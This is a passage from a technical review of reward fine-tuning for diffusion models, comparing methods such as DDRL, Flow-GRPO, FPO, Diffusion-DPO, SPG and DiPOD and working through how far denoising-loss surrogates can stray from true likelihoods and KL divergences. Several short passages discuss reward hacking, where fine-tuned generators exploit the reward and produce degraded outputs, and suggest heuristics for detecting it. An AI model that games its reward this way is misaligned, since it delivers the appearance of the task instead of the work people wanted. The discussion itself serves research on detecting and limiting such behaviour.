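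Many of the margins are small. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison would have about 400, and if half of those were ties, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Several of the 14B margins are smaller than that or not much larger. It is harder to attribute the consistent direction of the results to chance, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share videos and voters. About half the voters also wrote the paper and might recognise a method by its visual style even when its name is hidden.

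The table also gives limited support to the claim that only DDRL improves rewards in a way that people like. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the original model did. This indirect comparison suggests that voters might have preferred DanceGRPO to the original. But when voters compared the models directly, after 256 training iterations instead of the 128 used here, they preferred the original model to both baselines.

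The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty. DanceGRPO generates samples in 20 steps and trains on 12 of them, Flow-GRPO generates in 10 and trains on all 10, and DDRL generates in 20 and trains on 10. Ye and colleagues say that training on more steps optimises better. Unlike DDRL, Flow-GRPO also uses classifier-free guidance during training, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. More importantly, only DDRL trains on high-quality real videos during this stage. The main comparison does not include a run that continues training on those videos without a reward, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the extra supervised training.

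However, more than 15% of the paper's computing budget went to tuning the baselines. The tuning for Flow-GRPO covered values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and DDRL then used the chosen value, 0.01, without further tuning. Doubling DDRL's training to 256 iterations raised its VideoAlign rewards slightly, to 0.627 and 0.180 for the 2B model, and additional votes showed no loss of quality.

### Text rendering with synthetic data

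In an experiment on images, Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, with a text-recognition (OCR) score as the reward. To remove the advantage of real data, they computed the denoising loss only on images that the original model had generated, which makes the penalty a forward KL from p_ref. They then chose checkpoints with similar OCR scores.

| Method | OCR score | Vote difference against DDRL | ImageReward |
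|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.566 | not given | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 1.14 |

DDRL's recognition score was slightly lower than the baselines', but voters liked its images much better. The baselines tended to simplify the picture and put large captions in the middle. ImageReward, which was not used in training, also scored DDRL's images higher. Although many of the synthetic images contained badly written text, the model still learned to render text well. The penalty evidently preserved the style and backgrounds without stopping the text from improving.

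This is better evidence for the denoising loss than the video results are, because DDRL beat Flow-GRPO by a large margin without outside data. But it covers only one reward and one base model.

### Why the optimum may not matter much in practice

In theory, DDRL without its transform should favour high-scoring samples outside the data, but in these experiments it produced fewer of them than the baselines. This is most likely because training stops long before the optimum. The reward can only reinforce samples that the model already produces. If the pretrained model generates C once in a thousand samples, a group of eight contains C less than 1% of the time.

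The network's limited flexibility probably helps too. The 0.105 nats assumes a model that puts 10% of its samples away from the data and reproduces the data perfectly with the rest. A real network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so changes that produce oversaturated videos are likely to worsen its predictions on noised data as well, which raises the denoising penalty above this minimum. Both explanations could fail with longer training or a reward that is easier to exploit.

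A rise in the denoising loss on data can also warn of reward hacking. Ye and colleagues found that when a checkpoint's loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked. Their other signs are a steep rise in the reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation. They offer all three as rules of thumb and say they have no reliable automatic test.

The converse does not hold, because a model can produce absurd samples even if its loss barely rises. Under likelihood weighting, a model that generates 10% of its samples outside the data can raise the loss by as little as 0.105 nats. For the 3,072 Gaussian coordinates considered earlier, the smallest achievable loss was already about 10,600 nats, so the rise would be 0.001%.

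## Can the denoising loss replace the log-likelihood of a generated sample?

Many fine-tuning algorithms come from language models and need log p_θ(x_0) for particular samples. Diffusion versions often substitute the denoising loss on that sample. For one clean sample, averaging over noise only, write

ℓ_θ(x_0) = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖² dλ

With the likelihood weighting, w = 1, the ELBO is −ℓ_θ(x_0) plus a term that depends on the sample and the noising process but not on the network. That term disappears from gradients and from comparisons of two models on the same sample. Developers therefore use −ℓ_θ(x_0) wherever an algorithm needs log p_θ(x_0).

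### Policy gradients

The gradient of the average reward is

∇_θ E[r] = E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ A(x_0) ∇_θ log p_θ(x_0) ]

The advantage A is the sample's reward minus the average for its prompt. Subtracting the average does not change the expected gradient, because ∇_θ log p_θ averages to zero over the model's own samples. The substitution turns the gradient into

−E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ A(x_0) ∇_θ ℓ_θ(x_0) ]

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM; Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trains image models this way. It generates images, scores them, adds noise as in pretraining and multiplies each image's denoising loss by its advantage. The network learns to denoise above-average images better and below-average images worse. Training uses only the finished images, so any sampler can generate them, including a fast ODE sampler.

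Developers usually reuse each batch of samples for several updates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then weights each sample by p_θ(x_0)/p_old(x_0), where p_old is the model that generated it, and clips this ratio to limit the size of each update. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ratio with exp(ℓ_old − ℓ_θ), where ℓ_old and ℓ_θ are the sample's denoising losses under the two models. If the loss falls from 3.2 to 3.1, the ratio is 1.105. With a clipping limit of 1.2, a good sample stops contributing once its loss has fallen by 0.18. The method, FPO, trained policies from scratch for simulated robots, including a humanoid.

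### Learning from preferences

Diffusion-DPO, a method from 2023, learns from pairs of images in which a person preferred x^w to x^l. It assumes that this happens with probability σ(r(x^w) − r(x^l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). By the formula for the tilted distribution, the reward is β log(p_tilt/p_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Putting p_θ in place of p_tilt expresses the reward in terms of the model being trained. The constant cancels between the two images, so fitting the recorded preferences means minimising

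−log σ( β [ log( p_θ(x^w)/p_ref(x^w) ) − log( p_θ(x^l)/p_ref(x^l) ) ] )

This requires four log-likelihoods. Replacing each with a denoising loss gives

−log σ( β [ ℓ_ref(x^w) − ℓ_θ(x^w) − ℓ_ref(x^l) + ℓ_θ(x^l) ] )

Suppose the reference network's loss is 3.0 on both images, and the trained network's is 2.9 on the preferred image and 3.2 on the other. The bracket is then 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the trained network's losses had both risen above the reference, to 3.1 and 3.4, which is the problem Shan and colleagues observed.

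The full derivation, which Lai and colleagues present along with *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), contains several approximations:

- It compares the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of finished images. Averaged over the model's own trajectories to an image, the log-ratio exceeds the true one by the KL between the two models' trajectories to that image.
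- Nobody can easily sample the model's trajectories that end at a given image, so noising trajectories take their place. The average log-ratio is then exactly ELBO_θ − ELBO_ref.
- Jensen's inequality moves the average over noise levels outside −log σ, so that each update needs only one noise level per pair. This can only increase the loss, but sometimes by a lot. If two noise levels give arguments of +4 and −4, the loss at their mean is 0.69, while the mean of the two losses is 2.02.
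- The weights that depend on the signal-to-noise ratio become a constant. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) also describes this as the usual practice.

Replacing the model's trajectories with noising trajectories can raise or lower the loss, so the final loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the original. Shan and colleagues make the same replacement for robot behaviour.

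The pairs need not come from people. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) generates music with the current model, sorts the results into a better and a worse set, and applies the Diffusion-DPO loss or a variant for unpaired samples. Its stated aim is to raise the likelihood of the better set and lower that of the worse one. Across 20 rewards, the tuned models beat the original on the reward they were trained for in 81% of comparisons on average. When training used a suitable set of reference music and no human ratings, listeners preferred the tuned model's output about 61% of the time.

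### A difference of two lower bounds

Lowering a likelihood is where a lower bound causes trouble. Write gap_θ for log p_θ(x_0) − ELBO_θ(x_0), which is never negative. For the same sample under two models,

ELBO_θ − ELBO_old = log( p_θ(x_0)/p_old(x_0) ) − ( gap_θ − gap_old )

The change in the gap can have either sign, so the left-hand side is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the log-ratio. For example, if the log-likelihood falls from −10 to −11 while the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, the ELBO rises from −13 to −12. Diffusion-DPO's bracket contains four gaps, two positive and two negative.

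There is a further mismatch when an ODE sampler generates the samples, because the ELBO bounds the likelihood under the SDE sampler.

McAllister and colleagues exponentiate this identity:

exp(ELBO_θ)/exp(ELBO_old) = [ p_θ(x_0)/p_old(x_0) ] × [ exp(gap_old)/exp(gap_θ) ]

One argument for the substitution is that increasing the ELBO raises the log-likelihood and shrinks the gap between the two, and that both help. This is reasonable for samples with a positive advantage. The log-likelihood can fall for a while as the gap shrinks, but the ELBO can never exceed it, so the ELBO cannot keep rising unless the log-likelihood eventually rises too. If the gap starts at zero, any increase in the ELBO guarantees at least the same increase in the log-likelihood.

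For samples with a negative advantage, the method decreases the ELBO, which can happen because the likelihood falls or because the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood widens. A wider gap makes the ELBO less reliable for later updates. Even if the gap starts at zero, the likelihood may not fall.

### Two paths to one sample

Masked diffusion models for text make this failure easy to calculate. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, they hide tokens behind a mask symbol, and the network learns to fill them in. Suppose such a model writes a two-token text by filling in the positions in random order. It produces a particular text with probability 0.9 if the first position comes first and 0.1 if the second does. (The example is a calculation made for this text.) The likelihood is the mean of these path likelihoods, and the ELBO is the mean of their logarithms:

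| Path likelihoods | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −2.31 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 and 0.011 | 0.505 | −0.68 | −2.26 | 1.57 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

If the text has a low reward, moving from the first row to the second looks like progress because the ELBO falls. FPO's ratio is exp(−2.31 + 1.20) = 0.33, as though the text had become a third as likely, but the model still produces it half the time. In the third row, the ELBO is also much lower than in the first, although the text is slightly more likely. Sending the second path's likelihood to zero would lower the ELBO without limit, while the text's likelihood would stay near 0.5.

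The last row shows the error for a high-reward text, whose ELBO rises while its likelihood falls. This error is limited because the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood has reached zero, so the ELBO can rise further only if the likelihood rises too.

Lowering the ELBO is a poor way to lower the log-likelihood because their gradients differ. At the starting point, the log-likelihood changes at a rate of 1 with respect to either path's likelihood, while the ELBO changes at a rate of 0.56 for the likely path and 5 for the unlikely one. An update that lowers the ELBO therefore mostly suppresses the unlikely path, which already contributes less to the text's probability.

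Image models have a similar weakness. A network can raise its denoising loss on a bad image without limit by predicting the noise badly at some noise levels, even if it doesn't generate the image any less often.

### Using an upper bound

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by raising the ELBO for samples with a positive advantage and lowering an upper bound on the log-likelihood for samples with a negative one. Its objective is therefore a lower bound on the advantage-weighted log-likelihood, whatever the signs of the advantages.

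The upper bound raises the path likelihoods to a power k ≥ 1 before averaging:

log E[R] ≤ (1/k) log E[R^k]

In the example with k = 2, the bound rises from −0.45 to −0.36 as the path likelihoods change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01. Minimising the bound would therefore discourage this change. SPG applies a version of the bound token by token, up to a constant that does not depend on the network.

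This bound is harder to estimate than the ELBO, because the logarithm is outside the average. An estimate from only a few masked versions of a text is biased, and reducing the bias takes more computation. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore use a weighted mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO for negative advantages. The mixture is more stable, but it may lie below the log-likelihood, so the guarantee no longer holds. They derive and test the method only for masked text models.

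### Keeping the bound tight

If the gap stayed near zero, the ELBO could be used for both signs. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiPOD* that when the gap is zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the ELBO has the same gradient as the log-likelihood. This holds for an ideally pretrained model, but reward training then widens the gap and makes the gradient less accurate, a process they call double drift.

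The remedy is to keep training the model to denoise its own samples, whatever their reward. For FPO, this simply adds a constant to every advantage. With exact log-likelihoods the constant would have no effect on average, since ∇_θ log p_θ averages to zero. With the ELBO, what remains is

E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ ∇_θ ELBO_θ(x_0) ] = −E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ ∇_θ gap_θ(x_0) ]

so the extra term pushes the average gap down. The same equation means that subtracting the average reward is no longer harmless when the ELBO replaces the log-likelihood. If all rewards are positive, subtracting their average removes a term that would have kept the gap small.

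Jiang and colleagues measured the gap in a two-token model small enough to enumerate. The gap grew substantially under FPO and less under SPG, and adding their term limited its growth in both. They also trained LLaDA-8B, a masked text model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500) and two kinds of puzzle. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
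|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The gains on the puzzles are very large, but those on mathematics are at most 2.2 points. Jiang and colleagues say that results can differ substantially between random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

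DiPOD is the only one of these remedies tested on continuous data. In that test, a simulated humanoid learned to follow recorded movements, and reward and tracking time improved on both movements shown. But DiPOD tightened the bound only once, before reward training began, so the experiment provides little evidence about controlling the gap throughout training.

### Doing without the likelihood

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid the ratio in *GDSD*. They also object that the ELBO for text assumes random masking, while actual samplers often work block by block and keep the tokens the network is most confident about. So even a tight ELBO would describe a different distribution from the one that generated the text.

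Their method starts from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. If the distribution of finished texts is tilted and the masking stays the same, the best prediction of the clean text from a masked one is tilted too:

log p*(x_0 | x_t) = log p_base(x_0 | x_t) + ψ A(x_0) − (a constant for each x_t)

Here p_base combines the predictions of the previous and the reference model, and ψ sets the strength of the reward. GDSD trains the network to match the right-hand side by minimising the squared error. It removes the unknown constant by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary from each token's log-probability.

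A negative advantage now sets a finite target instead of pushing the loss up. The match is still approximate, because the network predicts each hidden token separately. For example, if only the texts AA and BB have a high reward, the two tokens should agree, but a product of separate probabilities cannot express this dependence. Tang and colleagues report that accuracy improved over earlier ELBO-based methods by up to 19.6% on planning tasks with one 7-billion-parameter model, and by 0.6% to 5% with LLaDA-8B.

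GDSD covers only discrete text. A text network outputs a probability for every candidate token, but an image network outputs only the average of the possible clean images, so it provides no log p_θ(x_0 | x_t) to match.

### A comparison on images

The most controlled evidence for images comes from *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. Choi, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, varying one part of the algorithm at a time. Their main reward was GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions.

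They compared two likelihood estimates. The first adds up the log-densities of the steps in the sampled trajectory, as in Flow-GRPO, and requires an SDE sampler. The second uses the denoising loss on the finished image and works with either sampler. They combined these with four objectives:

- EPG, a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty
- PEPG, which adds a penalty for moving far from p_old in one update
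- PAR, which fits log(p_θ/p_old) to the advantage by regression
- GRPO, which clips probability ratios and standardises rewards within a group

With exact likelihoods, the first three would all have the tilted distribution as their optimum. The KL penalty was the velocity anchor with constant weight. The table gives final GenEval scores for training without classifier-free guidance.

| Objective | Trajectory, SDE | Denoising loss, SDE | Denoising loss, ODE |
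|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| PEPG | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| PAR | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.94 |

The choice of objective made little difference with the ODE sampler, but training time differed more. PEPG with the denoising loss and an ODE sampler raised the score from 0.24 to 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours, compared with 423 for Flow-GRPO. The paper describes this as a 4.6-fold gain in efficiency for PEPG. The original model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it.

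Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters most, but much of the saving comes from the sampler that the denoising loss makes possible. With an SDE sampler, the denoising loss was only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO. The two samplers needed similar numbers of prompts to reach 0.95, but the SDE sampler took 40 steps per image, compared with 10 for the ODE sampler. The denoising loss did slightly worse in the table's only comparison that changes just the estimate, which uses EPG with an SDE sampler.

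The paper's comparison with AWM also depends on settings. AWM scored 0.89 in the paper's runs, which used no guidance. Xue and colleagues report that AWM reached 0.98, more than 16 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Relative speeds from different papers are therefore rough guides.

Training was stable with a constant weight on the velocity error and with an adaptive weight that divides each error by its own size. It was unstable with the likelihood weighting, (1 − t)/t, even though this is the only one of the three that gives the ELBO of the clean image, and so the most faithful likelihood estimate. One likely reason is the high variance that Song and colleagues found when they pretrained with likelihood weighting.

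### Why a biased estimate can train better

The trajectory estimate gives an unbiased gradient for the SDE sampler, so it is surprising that the denoising loss can compete with it. Xue and colleagues attribute this to noise. They show that raising the log-density of a sampling step is equivalent to denoising score matching with a different target from the one used in pretraining. Pretraining compares the network's score at x_t with the score given the clean sample, ∇log p(x_t | x_0), whereas the trajectory estimate compares it with the score given the next, slightly cleaner sample, ∇log p(x_t | x_s), where s is just below t.

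Both targets average to the true score. Averaging the second over every x_s that could lie between a given x_0 and x_t gives exactly the first. The reward depends only on x_0, so the variation in x_s adds noise to the second target but no information about the reward.

In the earlier example, with N(0, 1) data and noising process dx = −x/2 dt + dw, the target's variance given x_t is e^{−τ}/(1 − e^{−τ}), where τ is the time between x_t and the sample it is compared with. At t = 1, the clean target has τ = 1 and variance 0.58. The noisy target for a sampling step of length 0.02 has τ = 0.02 and variance 49.5, which is 85 times as large. When Xue and colleagues pretrained models on CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet, training converged more slowly with noisy targets than with clean ones.

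Their argument assumes that noising a generated sample gives the same distribution of x_t as the sampler's own trajectories to that sample, which is the condition for a zero gap. While the model stays close to a well-pretrained one, the denoising loss therefore gives a less noisy estimate and adds little bias, but the bias can grow as reward training continues.

Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, choose bias over noise deliberately. They derive a condition that the optimal velocity must satisfy, which includes both the expected reward and the future KL cost. Keeping the cost term would have required either a high-variance estimate or derivatives along a stored trajectory, so they drop it. The resulting method, RAM, trains the network towards the target

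v_ref(x_t, t) + r(x_0) ( (ε − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t) )

with 1/β absorbed into the scale of the reward and the target held fixed during each update. Expanding the gradient of the squared error shows that it equals the gradient of

‖v_θ − v_ref‖² + r(x_0) ‖v_θ − (ε − x_0)‖²

RAM is therefore reward-weighted denoising on the model's own samples plus a velocity anchor, although the ELBO does not appear in its derivation. DiffusionNFT, another 2025 method, also trains on noised versions of finished samples. Bergmeister and colleagues describe it as learning a direction of improvement by contrasting good and bad samples. In Choi and colleagues' runs, DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 on GenEval but took about twice as long as their own method.

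RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best reward in 50 times fewer training steps on GenEval, 48 times fewer on text rendering and 34 times fewer on PickScore, a learned model of human preference. Bergmeister and colleagues report no reward hacking or visible loss of quality, which they attribute to the anchor. RAM's fixed point is the tilted distribution when the reference is Gaussian and the reward is linear. In general, the two agree only to first order in r/β, so the approximation is least reliable when the reward is strong relative to the penalty.

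## How far can the surrogate lie from the true KL divergence?

We cannot compute the true KL divergence for a trained image model, so we cannot check a surrogate against it. The worked examples below all use Gaussians because we can calculate both quantities by hand for one-dimensional Gaussian data.

### A 10% error in the score

As in the earlier Gaussian example, let the data be N(0, 1) and the noising process dx = −x/2 dt + dw, now run until T = 10. The true score is −x at every time, and sampling also starts from N(0, 1). Suppose the network outputs −1.1x at every noise level, which is 10% too large in magnitude.

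The error is 0.1x in size, and its square averages 0.01 over the data. With g = 1, the bound on the forward KL is

½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.050 nats

To find what the SDE sampler generates, let τ be the time since sampling began. The sampler follows dx = −0.6x dτ + dw, where 0.6 is 1.1 − 0.5, so the variance V of its samples changes at the rate

dV/dτ = 1 − 1.2V

V starts at 1 and settles at 1/1.2 = 0.833. The true forward KL is

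½ (log 0.833 + 1.2 − 1) = 0.0088

The bound is therefore 5.7 times too large.

For the reverse KL, take the exact model as p_ref. The path KL averages over the trained model's own states, where x² averages V:

path KL = ½ × 0.01 × ∫_0^10 V dτ = 0.005 × 8.47 = 0.042

The endpoint KL is ½ (0.833 − 1 − log 0.833) = 0.0078, so the path KL is 5.4 times too large. Both ratios depend on T:

| T | Forward bound | Forward KL, SDE | Path KL | Endpoint KL, SDE | Forward KL, ODE |
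|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0040 | 0.0047 | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0088 | 0.022 | 0.0078 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0088 | 0.042 | 0.0078 | 0.359 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.0088 | 0.084 | 0.0078 | 2.19 |

The surrogates grow in proportion to T because every unit of time adds about the same amount. The true values level off because the sampler's fresh noise erases earlier errors. An error in the variance with 5 units of time left shrinks to e^{−6}, or 0.25%, of its size by the end of sampling. The path KL still includes that error in full because it measures differences between trajectories, even those that lead to the same sample.

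There is no standard correction factor. In the earlier example, where the network had the exact scores of N(0, 2), the bound equalled the true KL.

### The same network with an ODE sampler

The last column of the table concerns the ODE sampler, to which the bound does not apply. With the overstated score, the velocity is −x/2 + 0.55x = 0.05x. Going from t = 10 back to t = 0 multiplies every sample by e^{−0.5}, so the samples have variance e^{−1} = 0.368. The forward KL is then

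½ (−1 + e − 1) = 0.359

which is seven times the "bound". The reverse KL is 0.184, more than four times the path KL measured for the SDE sampler. Without fresh noise, the errors compound.

Errors can also cancel. If the network overstates the score by 10% for t above 5 and understates it by 10% for t below 5, the ODE first shrinks the samples and then expands them by the same factor, so it generates N(0, 1) exactly. The bound is still 0.050. The same loss can therefore occur with a KL of 0 or a KL of 0.359.

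Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, derive the exact difference. If p_t^ODE is the distribution of the ODE sampler's states at time t, the forward KL equals the bound plus

½ ∫_0^T g(t)² E[ (s_θ − ∇log p_t) · (∇log p_t^ODE − s_θ) ] dt

where the expectation is over noised data. The second factor compares the network's output with the score of the distribution that the ODE is actually producing. In the example, the network outputs −1.1x throughout, while the ODE's own score goes from −x at the start of sampling to −2.72x at the end. The extra term is 0.309, and 0.050 + 0.309 = 0.359. When the errors cancel, the extra term is −0.050.

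This matters because developers often train with a denoising loss and then generate with an ODE. The same problem affects methods such as Flow-GRPO, which use an SDE only for training. If users run the trained model with an ODE, the path KL measured in training does not limit how far their samples have moved from the reference.

### Restoring agreement between the samplers

The two samplers disagree here because −1.1x is the score of N(0, 0.909) at every noise level, but noising would move a variance of 0.909 towards 1, so no single distribution has these scores at all times. If the network instead output the exact scores of the noised versions of N(0, 0.909), it would still overstate the score by 10% at t = 0, but by only 0.5% at t = 3. Both samplers would then generate N(0, 0.909), and the forward KL and the bound would both be 0.0023.

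Deveney, Stanczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the ODE–SDE gap in score-based diffusion models through the Fokker–Planck equation*, turn this condition into a penalty. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how noising changes a density over time. Their network outputs a log density, up to a constant, so they can substitute it into the equation and penalise the residual. They prove that the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two samplers' distributions goes to zero as the residual does. This distance measures how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be small even when the KL is large.

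In experiments by Deveney and colleagues, adding the residual to the training loss brought the ODE and SDE distributions closer together. It could improve the ODE's samples, but sometimes made the SDE's samples worse. Enforcing the equation also tended to increase the score-matching error, so the two distributions can be closer to each other while fitting the data less well.

Lu and colleagues also train the network's derivatives to match those of the score, because the ODE's log density depends on the divergence of the network's output, and a tiny error in that output can have a steep slope. An error of 0.01 sin(100x), for example, never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. They prove that the ODE's forward KL is bounded if the errors in the score, in its first derivatives and in the gradient of its divergence are all small, provided the ODE's own score does not change too abruptly. Their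 training losses for these derivatives require no ODE solver.

On a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, ordinary score matching gave an ODE density that was clearly wrong in places, while the full method came close to the true density. Reported ODE likelihoods on CIFAR-10 also improved, without a loss of sample quality. The theorem assumes that the errors are small at every point, but training only reduces their average.

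### Bounds and likelihoods on images

Song and colleagues computed both the ODE likelihood and the SDE bound for 12 combinations of model and training method on each of two image datasets. The table shows some of their results as negative log-likelihoods in bits per dimension. VP and subVP are two noising processes. The new training combines likelihood weighting with the sampling correction.

| Dataset and model | Training | ODE | SDE bound | Difference |
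|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VP | original | 3.16 | 3.28 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, VP | new | 2.95 | 3.08 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet 32 × 32, deep subVP | original | 3.86 | 3.91 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet 32 × 32, deep subVP | new | 3.82 | 3.90 | 0.08 |

Across all the settings tested, the difference was 0.09 to 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 to 0.10 on ImageNet. For an image with 3,072 numbers, 0.1 bits per dimension is about 210 nats. The KL that a fine-tuning penalty is meant to limit might be only 10 nats.

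Changes in the bound can also differ from changes in the likelihood. For the ImageNet model in the table, the new training improved the ODE likelihood by 0.04 bits per dimension, or 85 nats per image, but the bound by only 0.01, or 21 nats. The published values are rounded, so the ratio of the two improvements is approximate.

The bound was never below the ODE's negative log-likelihood in these experiments, though no theorem guarantees this. Real networks' errors probably vary in sign across images and noise levels, so they may compound less than in the Gaussian example. But Song and colleagues tested networks trained only on data, using images from the dataset. Reward training pushes every sample towards the same property, so it can introduce errors that all point in the same direction.

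The measured difference also combines the looseness of the SDE bound with the difference between the two samplers. We cannot separate them without the SDE's own likelihood, so the measured difference is not a measurement of the gap.

### Text and the order of generation

In masked text models, the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood arises because a text's log-likelihood varies between generation orders, as in the earlier two-token example. If the log-likelihood were normally distributed across orders with standard deviation s, the gap would be s²/2, which is 0.5 nats at s = 1 and 50 nats at s = 10.

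Leading masked models choose which positions to reveal by a fixed rule, such as highest confidence, so only one order can lead to a given text. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the exact likelihood by replaying the rule on the text, revealing the true token at each step and adding up the log-probabilities. The probability-flow ODE for images likewise removes the randomness, leaving one trajectory per sample.

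For LLaDA-8B, the ELBO gives a perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token) of 15.29 on Wikitext, compared with DUEL's 14.50. On two other datasets, the values are 39.04 against 36.00 and 85.17 against 78.91. The differences are 0.05 to 0.08 nats per token, or 5 to 8 nats for a text of 100 tokens. In another experiment, a difference of 0.07 nats per token lowered the estimated compute that masked models need to match autoregressive ones from 15.9 to 9.4 times as much.

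The ELBO's error varies between texts, so it can change which text appears more likely, whereas a constant error would cancel out. Turok and colleagues had LLaDA-8B answer multiple-choice questions by picking the answer with the highest likelihood. Average accuracy on six tasks was 54.3% with the ELBO, 56.8% with the exact likelihood under the confidence rule and 58.5% with the exact likelihood from left to right. Preference training also compares likelihoods between samples, so the same error may affect it.

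These results do not isolate the Jensen gap, because DUEL also replaces random order with a fixed rule. The ELBO has the same value whichever rule the sampler uses, so it cannot rank samplers. DUEL agreed with a language-model judge on all 14 sampler comparisons where the judge had a clear preference. DUEL does not work for samplers that choose positions randomly or mask tokens again after revealing them.

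### Cutting off the smallest noise levels

Starting training at a small positive time hides differences smaller than the noise at that time. Suppose the reference generates N(0, 0.01²) and the trained model N(0.01, 0.01²). Their means differ by one standard deviation, so the KL is 0.5. With the noising process above, the noise at t = 0.001 has a standard deviation of 0.032, and the KL between the noised distributions is only 0.045. A surrogate that starts there can miss 91% of the divergence. At t = 10⁻⁵, the KL between the noised distributions is 0.45.

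Song and colleagues use Jensen's inequality again to correct for the cut-off when they report likelihoods. A training penalty normally has no such correction. Differences this small may be invisible in images, but in a molecule, a small shift in an atom's position can change the molecule's energy considerably.

### Sampling in a few steps

The continuous-time bound describes a sampler with infinitely many steps. With the exact score −x, a simple SDE sampler with step length h updates the sample by

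x ← (1 − h/2) x + √h z, with z ~ N(0, 1)

and its variance settles at 1/(1 − h/4). With 10 steps over T = 10, the variance is 1.333 and the forward KL is 0.019, more than twice the KL caused by the 10% score error. With 50 steps, it is 0.0006. The bound is zero in both cases because the network is perfect. With the overstated score, the 10-step KL drops to 0.0072, as the two errors partly cancel.

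The ODE sampler has no step error in this example because its exact velocity is zero. More generally, Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a trade-off in which fresh noise reduces accumulated errors but increases the error from finite steps. The ELBO for discrete steps avoids the problem, provided the sampler uses the same steps and variances as the ELBO. Song and colleagues' ODE solver needed roughly 500 network evaluations, so their likelihoods may be a poor guide to the same network run in 10 steps.

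### Guidance added at sampling

Classifier-free guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

s_guided = s_uncond + γ (s_cond − s_uncond), with γ > 1

Suppose the data are N(0, 1) without a prompt and N(1, 1) for a particular prompt. The two scores at time t are −x and −x + e^{−t/2}, so the guided score with guidance scale γ is −x + γ e^{−t/2}, which is the exact score of noised samples from N(γ, 1). At γ = 4.5, the SDE sampler generates samples with mean 4.5 instead of 1. The forward KL is 3.5²/2 = 6.1 nats, even though both network predictions are perfect and the denoising loss is at its minimum.

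Guidance can also magnify the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose training moves the prompt's mean from 1 to 1.2 and leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged. The KL to the reference is 0.02 without guidance. With γ = 4.5, the means are 4.5 and 5.4, and the KL is 0.405, about 20 times as large. If Δ_cond and Δ_uncond are the changes in the two predictions, the change in the guided prediction is

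γ Δ_cond − (γ − 1) Δ_uncond

If fine-tuning changes the conditional and unconditional predictions equally, guidance does not magnify the change. If only the conditional prediction changes, guidance multiplies the squared difference by γ², where γ is the guidance scale. A penalty computed without guidance therefore does not limit the KL of guided samples. Computing the penalty on the guided predictions of the fine-tuned and reference networks avoids the mismatch. However, guided scores are generally not the scores of any single noised distribution, so the ODE and SDE samplers can still produce different distributions.

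### Latents instead of pixels

In latent models such as Stable Diffusion, a separate decoder turns the generated latent into an image. If the trained model and the reference use the same decoder, the KL between their images is at most the KL between their latents, because applying the same function to both distributions cannot increase the KL. An upper bound on the reverse KL to p_ref in latent space therefore also holds for images.

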